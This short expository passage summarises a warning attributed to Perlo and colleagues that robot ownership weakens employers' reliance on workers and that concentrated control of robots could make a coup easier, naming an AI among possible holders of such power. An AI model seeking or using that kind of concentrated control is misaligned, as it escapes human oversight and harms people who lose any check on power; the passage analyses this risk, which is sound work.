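The same reasoning applies to the people who own robots. Perlo and colleagues warn that employers with robots will depend less on workers and have less reason to respond to their needs, and that concentrated control of robots might make a coup easier. A person, government or AI that needs a million workers has to keep most of them willing to come to work, but a million capable robots would remove that need.
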